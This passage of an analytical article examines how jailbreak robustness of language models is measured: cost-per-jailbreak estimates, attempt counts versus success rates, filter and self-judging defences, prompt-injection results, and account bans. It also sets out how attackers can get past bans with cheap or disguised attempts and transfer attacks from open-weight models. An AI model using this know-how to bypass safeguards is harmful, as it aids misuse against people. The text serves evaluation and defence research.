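3. They ran it on all 72 requests in the domain and called it universal if at least 75% succeeded.

A variant that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing the first stage, while one that works 10% of the time has a 0.5% chance.

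The table shows the number of variants that were universal in at least one domain and two kinds of price. The average price is the total spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The modelled prices come from a formula for an attacker who stops after finding one universal jailbreak.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
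| Universal, of 1,000 random variants | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal, of 500 expert variants | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average price, all domains | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |
| Modelled price, chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Modelled price, biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Modelled price, radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
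| Modelled price, explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Modelled price, cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

Based on the averages, random search cost about $3,700 in total on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The first stage alone took 40 attempts per variant, or about 630 attempts for each jailbreak found on Grok and 2,200 on Gemini. Each jailbreak on Gemini took 3.5 times as many first-stage attempts as on Grok but cost 4.8 times as much, because testing a variant was more expensive on Gemini.

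The two kinds of price are easy to confuse. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says Grok's price for cyber alone fell to $24, while the modelled price is $206. It also says $58 is enough to develop an attack that works in every domain. The technical results don't support that, because a jailbreak counted even if it was universal in only one domain, and none was universal in biology on Grok 4.5.

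Without a jailbreak, the same harmful questions would have shown little of the difference between models. When the researchers repeated each of the 360 plain requests ten times, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each gave harmful help on one request, Grok on 15, and Fable 5 on none.

### The cost formula

Timm and colleagues model an attacker who tests variants in random order, gives each a short screening test, and fully tests only those that pass. With their default settings, the expected cost is

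cost = c × [8 + s·(103 − 8)] × V/W × R

Here c is the average price of one attempt, based on the tokens used and the provider's prices. An attempt that a filter blocks before the model replies uses few tokens, so a strong filter can make each attempt cheaper while making success less likely.

The bracketed term is the average number of attempts per variant. Every variant gets eight screening attempts, and the share s that passes goes on to the full test of 103 attempts.

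The sample size of 103 comes from a standard calculation. With that many trials, a test can have an 80% chance of accepting a variant that works 85% of the time and only a 5% chance of accepting one that works 75% of the time. This requires a pass mark of about 85 successes, but the formula sets it at 78, which is 75% of 103 rounded up, so a variant with a true success rate of 75% would pass nearly half the time.

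V is the number of variants tested and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker tries V/W variants on average. Before calculating W, the researchers reduce the success rates of borderline variants. A variant that succeeded on exactly 75% of requests adds a little over a third to W, and one that succeeded on 85% adds almost 1.

R is the redundancy factor, which raises the cost when the successful variants share many techniques.

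Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 20% of variants pass the screening, and W is 30 out of 1,000. The attacker makes 27 attempts per variant on average and goes through about 33 variants, for a total of 900 attempts, or $45. If R is 3, the formula gives $135.

Screening cuts the modelled price for chemical requests from $719 to $102 on Grok and from about $3,300 to $307 on Gemini. Grok remained the cheapest model to break, followed by Gemini, under every setting the researchers tried.

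With those checks included, the modelled price falls when the attacker demands a more reliable jailbreak, because the full test shortens from 142 attempts at a 60% standard to 25 at 90%. Finding a jailbreak that meets the stricter standard can't be easier, though, since any that meets 90% also meets 60%. The formula therefore partly measures how much the attacker pays to be sure of a jailbreak, as well as how hard it is to find.

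### Does similarity make the search longer?

For an attacker who picks variants at random, only the number of working variants matters. With 10 working variants out of 1,000, the earlier average of about 91 attempts applies whether the ten are nearly identical or completely different. This conflicts with Timm and colleagues' justification for the redundancy factor, which compares a group of similar jailbreaks to one slightly bigger needle in a haystack, which is harder to find than many scattered needles.

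Similarity does matter if the attacker searches in a different order. The table gives calculated averages for 1,000 variants in 100 families of ten, with ten working variants in total.

| Search order | All ten in one family | Ten different families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 91 | 91 |
| One variant from each family, then a second from each, and so on | 51 | 91 |
| Every variant in one family, then every variant in the next | 496 | 87 |

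Similarity between variants can therefore make the search shorter or longer. An attacker who knows which variants resemble each other can avoid repeating failures and find a cluster of successes sooner. However, the redundancy factor can only raise the cost. The formula also applies it to an attacker who searches in random order, for whom it should be 1.

With this factor, the formula also barely distinguishes weak models from very weak ones. If K variants work equally well and any two share a fraction r of their techniques, R is 1 + (K − 1)·r. With r = 0.2 and 1,000 variants, V/W × R is 280 when ten variants work, 208 when 100 work, and 202 when 500 work. In the last case, the attacker needs only two variants on average.

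Similarity between jailbreaks is worth measuring separately because it affects how long a jailbreak stays useful and how much work the developer has to do, but not how long a random search takes to find the first one. A developer may be able to block ten similar jailbreaks with one fix, while ten unrelated ones may need ten fixes.

For an attacker who searches at random and needs only one jailbreak, the simple average of $58 or $278 estimates the expected cost. The modelled prices are higher partly because they leave out the cheap middle stage of the real test and count borderline variants as fractions. The redundancy factor probably accounts for much of the rest of the difference.

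### What the $14,200 bound means

When no variant works, W is close to zero and the formula gives an extremely high price. In that case, the researchers set W to 3, following the 3/n rule. If 1,000 random variants all fail, the estimated average search is therefore at least 333 variants.

Timm and colleagues calculate a lower bound of $14,200 on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists. They say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least that much, but if the true average were exactly $14,200, about 63% of attackers would spend less. Half would succeed for under about $9,800, and one in twenty for under about $730.

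The dollar amount is also puzzling because it is the same for all four models, although their prices differ, and the same with and without screening. For 333 variants, $14,200 is about $43 each, or 41 cents per attempt if every variant gets the full 103 attempts. With screening, nearly every variant on a strong model would fail after eight attempts, and the formula would give about $1,100 at the same price per attempt. The published bound appears to include all 103 attempts on every variant.

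This doesn't change the ranking. None of the 500 expert variants worked on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol either, while most worked on Grok. There is therefore strong evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist this set of attacks, but much weaker evidence that breaking them costs at least $14,000.

### What the price leaves out

The researchers' automated judge missed 23.6% of the real successes in a set of 600 human-labelled replies. If it missed the same share everywhere, a variant that worked on every request would score only about 76%, barely enough to count as universal. The effect is probably smaller, because most of the set was deliberately balanced between apparent successes and failures. Still, the test probably missed some universal jailbreaks, which would make the prices too high.

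The prices also leave out the cost of building the tools and judging the replies. Timm and colleagues say that for attackers who don't have their tools, the figures are useful for comparing models but not as absolute prices. A provider could double the price of breaking its model by doubling what it charges per token, without making the model any safer.

The price is for the cheapest result within one set of attacks, and other methods could be cheaper or more effective. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said the test was deliberately not the hardest possible, since it excluded attacks that adapt to refusals. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can work especially well on the most robust models but cost much more to run.

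Once an attacker has a universal jailbreak that works 75% of the time, each further harmful answer takes about 1.3 attempts on average. The jailbreak may also be easy to pass on to people who couldn't have found it themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed rating jailbreaks by how easy they are to deploy, how much capability they unlock and how widely they work, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

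OpenAI reports that its newer model GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and on internal and external attacks. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 5.7% chance of success against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models were released in November 2026.

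The 1/p shortcut converts those rates to averages of at least 18 and 71 attempts. These averages can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's prices, because Gray Swan counts single breaks, some of which took several messages, while FAR.AI prices the search for an attack that works on most of a domain.

### Expert hours

For strong models, most of the cost may be an expert's time. FAR.AI's results show that expertise can reduce the number of variants an attacker has to try. On Grok, 77% of the expert's variants were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, so an attacker with the expert's list would need 1.3 variants on average instead of 16. On Gemini, the average would be about 2 instead of 56. FAR.AI's headline prices cover only random search, so they don't include the value of the expert's experience.

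The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has measured how long its team takes to find universal jailbreaks. In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) compared the team's times for two models released six months apart. The older one took about 10 minutes and the newer one over 7 hours. The team had still jailbroken every model it had tested.

The time needed to break safeguards also varied widely between domains and developers. For one model, it took about 5 hours to break the safeguards against biological misuse, but about 10 minutes to break those against other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about 5 hours. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to developers' investment in safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly more robust in a competition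 his team ran with Gray Swan.

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. The 10 minutes was the time needed to apply a public attack the team already knew, and doesn't include the time someone else spent inventing it. The 7 hours may include more time spent inventing attacks, so the two figures don't necessarily measure the same task.

Chance could also explain some of the difference. Suppose each figure comes from a single search and the chance of success per minute is constant. Even if the two models were equally hard to break, the newer one would take at least 42 times as long in about one case in 43. The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that the newer model was harder to break, but poor evidence of how much harder. Under the same assumptions, a single search of 7 hours is consistent with a true average of about 2 to 280 hours.

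The time needed also depends on the testers' skill. Davies says attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders have made progress. If his team was more skilled when it tested the newer model, the increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours understates how much the safeguards improved. Someone with less experience might need far longer than 7 hours, or never succeed.

Large red-teaming programs add up the hours of many people. A 2025 study of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen prompts and replies, describes thousands of hours of red-teaming. If a program recorded 3,000 hours without a success, the 3/n rule would put the average time to a success at 1,000 hours or more, with 95% confidence. This bound assumes that every hour has the same chance of success. But three hundred people who each spend ten hours on familiar attacks may never think of an attack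 that one specialist would find after 50 hours.

Total hours also depend on what testers count. One person may spend an hour writing a single prompt, while another runs a program that sends thousands. A useful report would separate people's working time from programs' running time, and give the number of attempts, the experts' experience and any attacks they already knew.

Automation makes expert hours even harder to interpret. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, and it succeeds more often than human red-teamers, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of July 2026*. An attacker with a similar tool could replace many hours of expert work with computing. If an expert charges $100 an hour, 7 hours of work costs $700. A program that did the same job for $50 in computing would cut that cost by more than 90%, even if the model's safeguards stayed the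 same.

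## Where attempt counts and success rates disagree

A single-sample refusal rate only loosely bounds how often an attacker can succeed by repeating the same attack. Suppose a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time, averaged over all requests. If one request in a hundred always gets through and the rest never do, ASR@100 is also 1%. If every request has a 1% chance of getting through on each attempt, ASR@100 is 63%. Any other spread of success rates with the same average gives an ASR@100 between 1% and 63%.

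Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 shows how wide this range can be. Anthropic tested the model as a coding agent on 61 malicious requests, ten times each, and published the average refusal rate, 90.25%. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in ten runs could be about 10%, if the same requests succeeded every time, or about 64%, if every request had the same success probability p. For the older Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 95.24%, the range is about 5% to 39%. Because the ranges overlap, a reader can't tell from these averages which model better resists ten attempts.

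### Rankings that reverse as N grows

When Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1 mini with HarmBench requests, random text changes had a lower ASR@1 than the trained text generator, but a higher success rate by 15 attempts. Which attack an evaluator judged more dangerous would therefore have depended on whether they stopped at one attempt or 15.

Attempt counts and success rates can disagree when one attack works very well on a few requests and another works occasionally on many. Suppose attack A succeeds half the time on 40% of requests and never on the others, while attack B succeeds 10% of the time on every request. The table gives the calculated results.

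| Measure | Attack A | Attack B | Looks stronger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASR@1 | 20% | 10% | A |
| ASR@5 | 39% | 41% | B |
| ASR@20 | 40% | 88% | B |
| N_20% | 1 | 3 | A |
| N_50% | Never | 7 | B |
| Average attempts, breakable requests only | 2 | 10 | A |
| Average attempts, all requests | Infinite | 10 | B |

Different attempt counts can also rank A and B differently, so replacing success rates with attempt counts doesn't settle the ranking. A is the better choice for an attacker who will accept an answer to any of the requests, and B is better for an attacker who needs an answer to a particular one. An evaluator has to decide which attacker matters before choosing between the rows.

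### Similar success rates, different effort

Zhang and colleagues compared two attacks on three open models with no added defence. One attack randomly changed characters in the request before each attempt, while the other re-encoded the request in a fixed form and sent the identical prompt every time. Each attack had 100 attempts at each of 100 requests.

| Model | Random changes: success per attempt | Random changes: ASR@100 | Re-encoding: success per attempt | Re-encoding: ASR@100 |
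| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 89% | 50% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17% | 92% | 50% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4% | 62% | 52% | 97% |

On Llama and Qwen, the two attacks have almost the same success rate after 100 attempts. But the median number of attempts to first success was 1.5 to 1.8 for re-encoding and 11.2 to 25.2 for random changes, depending on the model. The Gemma medians exclude requests that an attack never broke, 38 for random changes and three for re-encoding, so they understate the difference between the attacks.

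An evaluator could see this difference from the success rate per attempt, without an attempt count. ASR@100 hides it because both attacks have succeeded on nearly every prompt by the hundredth attempt.

The two attacks' results also diverge once the model has a defence. With SAGE, which has the model assess a request before answering, random changes succeeded on 3 requests against Llama within 100 attempts, while re-encoding succeeded on 67.

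A success rate at a fixed N can also hide an improvement in a defence. Anthropic used an automated attacker from Gray Swan to test prompt injection in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended thinking, added safeguards cut the share of successful attempts from 45.26% to 8.70%. The attacker still broke all 40 scenarios, so ASR@200 was 100% either way. By the 1/p shortcut, the average number of attempts needed for a success is at least 2.2 without the safeguards and at least 11.5 with them.

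Gray Swan had trained the attacker on this model, so the absolute figures are probably pessimistic. The safeguards blocked about four fifths of the attempts that used to succeed, but someone who saw only the number of broken scenarios would conclude that they did nothing.

### Blocking more attempts without protecting more requests

On Gemma 2 9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of re-encoding attempts, but the attack eventually succeeded on 12 of 100 requests. Zhang and colleagues ran the same attack against a separate filter model placed in front of Gemma. The filter stopped only 95.6% of attempts, yet the attack succeeded on fewer requests, 10.

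The table adds some figures calculated from these results.

| | SAGE | Separate filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attempts out of 10,000 | About 20 | About 440 |
| Requests broken within 100 attempts | 12 | 10 |
| Successes per broken request | About 2 | About 44 |
| ASR@10 | At most about 2% | Probably close to 10% |

The filter let through more than 20 times as many attempts as SAGE, but they were concentrated on a few requests. It always gives the same result for the same prompt, so it either blocks a request every time or passes it to a model that complies about half the time. SAGE failed on slightly more requests, but only rarely on each one.

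Zhang and colleagues then set Gemma's temperature to 0, which removes nearly all the variation between attempts with a fixed prompt. SAGE lost no requests and the filter lost nine. With no defence, the number of lost requests fell from 97 to 74. The researchers attribute SAGE's failures at the higher temperature to its design, which has the model judge the request and answer it in a single response. Each new attempt therefore gives the attacker a new judgement as well as a new answer.

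The difference between 12 and 10 is too small to show that the filter is better, since in a similar SAGE test on Gemma, 15 requests were broken in one run and 8 in another. Only one of those 15 produced operationally useful details, so many of SAGE's failures may have been of little use to an attacker. The comparison still shows that one defence can stop far more attempts than another and yet protect about the same number of requests from an attacker who tries 100 times.

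Another defence, SemanticSmooth, paraphrases each request five times and takes a majority vote. On Llama and Qwen, it reduced the success rate per attempt from about 50% to about 33%, but ASR@100 fell by only two and four percentage points. These drops were small even though the test accidentally favoured the defence by showing its internal judge the original request instead of the disguised one. On Gemma, ASR@100 fell further, from 97% to 54%.

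The two measures can move in opposite directions. In the coding test of Mythos 5, safeguards reduced successful prompt injections from 0.45% to 0.41% of attempts, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Anthropic explains that some scenarios went from no successes in 200 attempts to one, and that the increase is not statistically significant. A scenario counts as broken after a single success, so ASR@200 is very sensitive to rare successes.

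An average over attempts has the opposite weakness, because it can hide a single scenario that is easy to attack. In a test of computer use with 14 scenarios, Anthropic found that 0.54% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking and no safeguards. All of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario. An attacker would need about 13 attempts on average in that scenario, while all 200 attempts failed in each of the other 13 scenarios. Applying the 1/p shortcut to the overall rate gives 185 attempts, which describes neither the vulnerable scenario nor the others.

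Varying the prompt between attempts also affected the two defences differently. On Llama with the separate filter, sending the same re-encoded prompt 100 times succeeded on 13 requests. Rewording the request before each re-encoding raised the number to 57. With SAGE, the same change raised it only from 67 to 74, which could be chance. Filters that give fixed verdicts are vulnerable to new prompts, while a model that judges its own input can also fail when the attacker resends the same prompt.

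### Refusing plain requests

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports a much larger gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when FAR.AI made them directly, and with up to 99.4% under one fixed attack.

The 99.4% is the highest result, so some were lower. Still, a refusal rate of 99.7% would place Kimi among the safest models on many charts, and readers could learn almost nothing from it about how Kimi responds to this attack.

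An attempt count based on plain requests would have been just as misleading. Taking 1/p turns 0.3% into an average of at least 333 attempts, but an attacker who knows the fixed attack may need only one. Repeating a plain request measures how many attempts someone who doesn't know any jailbreaks would need. Zhang and colleagues' results for Llama with SAGE show the same problem on a smaller scale. Repeating each plain request 100 times succeeded for 7 requests, while repeating the re-encoded versions 100 times succeeded for 67.

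In FAR.AI's price comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol similarly tied on plain requests, but only Gemini had any universal jailbreaks.

A high refusal rate on plain requests shows only that an attacker will have to use some kind of attack, but a low rate is still a warning sign, because it means the model often complies without one.

### Reporting success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Anthropic's system cards report prompt injection results for several numbers of attempts, but the Mythos 5 card reports refusal rates for malicious requests to agents only as averages.

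For that card, Gray Swan measured the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 100 attempts, over 19 scenarios. It used attacks from a public competition, choosing ones that had worked on several models. The table gives the results for 1 and 100 attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | 9.6% |

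The models are indistinguishable after one attempt, but after 100, the attacker is twice as likely to have succeeded against Opus 4.8 as against Mythos 5. Rounding is part of the reason. Under the formula for repeated attempts, the 9.6% chance of success against Opus 4.8 after 100 attempts requires an average p of at least 0.10%, while the 4.8% chance against Mythos 5 requires only about 0.05%, and both can round to 0.1%. So the models may differ by a factor of two even on the first attempt. Confirming this from first attempts alone would take tens of thousands of trials per model.

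Measuring the success rate at several values of N also shows how quickly the attacker's progress slows. A constant p of 0.1% would give a 9.5% success rate after 100 attempts, which is very close to the result for Opus 4.8, but the results for the older Opus 4.5 fell far below what a constant p predicts.

The table doesn't show how many attempts an attacker would need for a 50% chance of success, because none of the models came close to that rate. It supports only a statement like "about 100 attempts for a 4.8% chance". A constant p of 0.1% would put the 50% point at about 700 attempts, but the test doesn't show that p stays constant for that long.

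A month later, the Opus 5 card used a newer benchmark and stopped at 15 attempts. The last column below shows what we would expect if p were constant.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | Predicted at 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

With one attempt, an attacker is about 15 times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. With 15 attempts, the ratio is 10. Both ratios are correct, but an attempt count may be easier to understand. One attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol gives the attacker a better chance than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on this benchmark.

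The success rate against Opus 4.8 after one attempt is 0.1% in the first table and 0.5% in the second. The model is the same, so the difference comes from the attacks and scenarios. Comparisons between older and newer cards need the same care. The Decoder reported a 63% success rate after 100 attempts against Opus 4.5, and up to 92% against rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. It isn't clear that the tests of Opus 4.5 and Mythos 5 used equally strong attacks, so the thirteenfold drop to Mythos 5's 4.8% may overstate the improvement.

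Anthropic warns that the Opus 5 card's result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable with the others, because the competition that supplied the attacks had included that model. It also cautions that testing with a fixed set of attacks can give a false sense of security, since a model may resist known attacks and still fail against new ones.

Results for one type of task may not apply to another. According to VentureBeat, prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

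Those last two percentages equal 11/14 and 8/14, and Anthropic's later cards use 14 computer-use scenarios. If the test of Opus 4.6 also used 14, the apparent benefit of the safeguards comes from three scenarios.

### Whether a jailbreak works twice

ASR@N counts a request as broken after one success, even if the same prompt would fail on the next hundred attempts, so raising N can only increase it. Monteuuis and colleagues propose the opposite standard, counting a jailbreak only if k trials in a row succeed. If a prompt works with probability s each time, it passes with probability s^k, so raising k can only reduce the share of jailbreaks that pass.

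They apply the rule at two stages. When collecting jailbreaks, they can send each candidate prompt to the model up to ten times and keep it only if the judge labels every response harmful. When evaluating the collected jailbreaks, they can require up to ten harmful verdicts in a row.

The drop in success rates when ten verdicts are required reflects noise in the judge, not how reliably jailbreaks work. For example, if seven of ten responses are clearly harmful and three are borderline cases that the judge flags half the time, a single round of verdicts can give a success rate anywhere from 70% to 100%. If a response counts only when the judge flags it ten times in a row, the rate is almost always 70%.

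The collection stage is more relevant to an attacker. When ten successes were required at that stage instead of one, the share of jailbreaks that later passed ten verdicts rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. Prompts that have worked only once are therefore less dependable than those that have worked ten times, although some of the gain comes from removing borderline responses that are hard for the judge to classify. The evaluation set had only ten requests, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

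How often a successful prompt works again depends on whether it succeeded because of its wording or by chance. If one prompt variant in 100 always works and the rest never do, a variant that has just succeeded will keep succeeding. But if every variant works 1% of the time, the successful one will fail on 99% of later attempts.

The two defences on Gemma come close to these extremes. A prompt that got past the separate filter worked about 44% of the time, while one that broke SAGE worked about 2% of the time. Repeating a success with the same prompt would therefore take two or three more attempts on average against the filter and 50 or more against SAGE. ASR@100 doesn't measure this advantage of SAGE.

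Requiring ten successes in a row is a very strict standard when an attacker can retry. A prompt that works half the time meets it in only about one of every 1,000 ten-attempt tests, yet it gives the attacker a harmful answer every two attempts on average. The strict standard makes more sense when retries are impossible or risky. Even then, reporting the success rate per attempt, s, is more informative, because a reader can use it to calculate both the chance of k successes in a row and the average number of attempts per harmful answer.

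### The case for single-attempt rates

The single-sample refusal rate is the right measure for most people who send a harmful request, because they aren't running a program that repeats it thousands of times. If a million people each sent the re-encoded request to Gemma once, about 2,000 would succeed against SAGE and about 44,000 against the separate filter. These totals would be the same whether the successes were spread over many requests or concentrated on a few. On this evidence, a provider worried about casual misuse should prefer SAGE, even though the two defences are about equal against someone who tries 100 times.

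Single-attempt tests also require far fewer responses. Zhang and colleagues generated 10,000 responses for every combination of model, attack and defence, while one attempt at each request would have required 100. A developer who wants to compare dozens of training runs may not be able to run the longer test on each one.

The success rate per attempt is also more stable. It changed by at most 0.32 percentage points when Zhang and colleagues repeated tests with different random seeds. That stability comes from averaging over 10,000 attempts, though, so a test with 100 attempts wouldn't have it.

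Monteuuis and colleagues found the same order among three attacks whether they required one harmful verdict or ten. This suggests that random variation in a single judge's verdicts had little effect on the ranking. The choice of judge might still matter, since Nguyen and colleagues found that different judges reversed the order of attacks.

Any measure of refusal needs to be paired with a test of harmless requests, because an attacker would never succeed against a model that refuses everything. Single-sample rates are easy to pair with such a test. Mythos 5 refused fewer malicious coding requests than Opus 4.8, but helped with 99.64% of the legitimate ones, compared with 94.84% for Opus 4.8.

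A very low success rate per attempt gives some protection against persistent attackers. The chance of at least one success in N attempts can't exceed N times the chance on each, so if one attempt succeeds on 0.1% of requests, 100 attempts with the same attack will succeed on at most 10%. At a refusal rate of 99%, the limit for 100 attempts is 100%, so it guarantees no protection. The limit also doesn't apply if the attacker switches to a different attack.

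Evaluators often already have the data for a better report. Anthropic ran each malicious coding request ten times, so it could have published ASR@10 next to the 90.25% refusal rate without running any more attempts.

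## How many attempts a defender can allow

A model that takes 1,000 attempts to break on average is fairly safe from someone who can make 50 attempts, but not from someone who can make a million. An attempt count is therefore only meaningful when compared with the number of attempts an attacker can make, which the defender partly controls.

### Online and offline guessing

A website can slow down or lock out an online attacker, who guesses passwords through the login page, but it has no control over an offline attacker with stolen password data.

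Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot, in *An Administrator’s Guide to Internet Password Research*, estimate that a password is probably safe from online attackers if it survives about 10^6 guesses, and from offline attackers if it survives about 10^14. At one guess every ten seconds, a million guesses take nearly four months. A machine that tests ten billion guesses per second tests 10^14 in under three hours.

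Extra strength between the two thresholds achieves little. A password that survives 10^9 guesses is stronger than it needs to be against online attacks, but a determined offline attacker can still guess it. *Pushing on String*, a later article by the same researchers, calls the range between the thresholds the "don't care" region. Florêncio and his colleagues also found that offline attacks are possible in far fewer situations than people generally believe.

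To limit online guessing, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow at most 100 consecutive failed attempts with one password or device on one account. The site must then disable that login method until the owner sets it up again. NIST describes the limit as a compromise between the chance of a correct guess and the trouble of recovering an account. Against a random six-digit code, 100 guesses have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

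The limit applies to consecutive failures, and NIST recommends resetting the count when the owner logs in. If the owner logs in every day, an attacker could make 99 guesses a day without triggering the lock. The attacker would need about 28 years to make a million guesses, but only a year and a half to make the 55,000 that would break a quarter of the accounts in Bonneau's Yahoo study.

Lockouts also let an attacker shut out the owner by guessing wrongly on purpose. To reduce this risk, NIST suggests tests that detect bots, waits that grow from 30 seconds to an hour, and checks on the location and timing of login attempts.

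### The chance of success before a ban

Companies that host a language model can also limit attempts, but the limit applies to the attacker's account. Locking a password-protected account stops everyone from guessing its password, whereas a banned jailbreaker can open another account and send the same request.

With a rate limit, the number of attempts an attacker needs determines how long the attack takes. If an attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average and the provider allows 50 a day per account, the attack takes about 20 days with one account, or about one day with 20 accounts.

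To see what a ban does, suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt triggers a ban with probability d. An attempt can end in three ways:

- It succeeds, with probability p.
- It fails and the provider bans the account, with probability (1 − p)d.
- It fails without a ban, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and the attacker tries again.

The third outcome leaves the attacker where they started, so only the first two matter in the end. The chance that success comes before a ban is

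p/(p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 0.001 and d = 0.01, this is 0.001/0.01099, or about 9%. The attacker needs 1 divided by this chance, or about 11 accounts on average:

average accounts = 1 + d(1 − p)/p

The second term is the average number of failures, (1 − p)/p, multiplied by the chance that each one leads to a ban. The table gives the average number of accounts for other values.

| Success per attempt | Ban after 1 in 1,000 failures | Ban after 1 in 100 | Ban after 1 in 10 |
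| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.1 | 2.0 | 10.9 |
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 11 | 101 |
| 0.01% | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |

Bans hardly matter when the chance of a ban, d, is much smaller than the chance of success, p, because the attacker usually succeeds first. The effects of refusal training and bans multiply, so making success ten times rarer and bans ten times more likely raises the average number of bans before a success about a hundredfold.

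With bans, the attacker in the example still needs 1/p = 1,000 attempts on average, but has to spread them over 11 accounts, with about 91 attempts on each. If an attempt costs 5 cents and an account costs $5, the bans raise the average cost from $55 to about $105. If each new account requires a verified identity, bans may stop the attacker altogether.

### When bans fail

Bans are weak when accounts are cheap or when failed attempts look harmless. Compare two attacks, one blunt and one well disguised:

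| | Blunt attack | Disguised attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success per attempt | 1% | 0.1% |
| Ban per failed attempt | 20% | 0.1% |
| Average attempts | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average accounts | 21 | 2 |

The disguised attack takes ten times as many attempts but about a tenth as many accounts. An attacker who has trouble getting accounts will prefer it, so a provider that measures only attempts may concentrate on the wrong attack.

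The formula also assumes that d stays constant. In practice, a provider can look at an account's whole history, which makes a ban more likely with each suspicious request. It may also recognize a banned person's next account by the payment card or the wording of the prompts. Both make bans more effective than the formula predicts. But the attacker may learn what triggers a ban and avoid it on later accounts.

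### The cost to honest users

A provider could raise d by banning people on weaker evidence, but then it would also ban more honest users. If a service handles 100 million honest messages a day and one in a million wrongly triggers a ban, it would ban 100 honest users every day.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. A year earlier, the half-year total was 690,000 bans (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025).

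These figures cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they don't show d for jailbreak attempts. They also don't show how many bans were mistaken. The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.4% of the total, but most banned users never appealed. If 11% of all bans were mistaken, that would be 1.2 million accounts. The true share is probably lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

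Refusing a request does less harm than banning the person who sent it, so a provider can refuse on weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the cybersecurity filter on Claude Fable 5 deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. The service sends these requests to an older model instead. If every block counted towards a ban, programmers could lose their accounts over routine debugging. The value of d is therefore likely to be much lower than the share of attempts that a filter stops.

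### Models that nobody monitors

With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, no provider counts the attempts or bans anyone, so d is zero in the formula and one "account" is always enough. At one attempt per second, an attacker needs less than three hours on average to succeed with a request for which p = 0.0001.

No provider can limit the attempts of an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, just as no website can limit guesses against a stolen password file. Raising the expected number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 would matter a great deal if a provider allowed 100 attempts per account, but it delays an attacker with a suitable computer by only a few hours. The attacker can also retrain the model to stop refusing, which makes the original attempt count irrelevant. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack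 oversight* reports researchers' concerns about such models.

Open-weight models can also weaken the limits on hosted ones. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked on leading systems. For such transfer attacks, p in the ban formula should be the success rate of prompts the attacker has already tested elsewhere, which may be far higher than the rate for untested prompts.

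### One success among many targets

Limits on attempts per account also do little against an attacker who doesn't care which account they get into. In the Yahoo study, the most popular password opened 1.1% of accounts. Someone who tries it once on each of 100 accounts has a 67% chance of opening at least one, without coming near any lockout limit.

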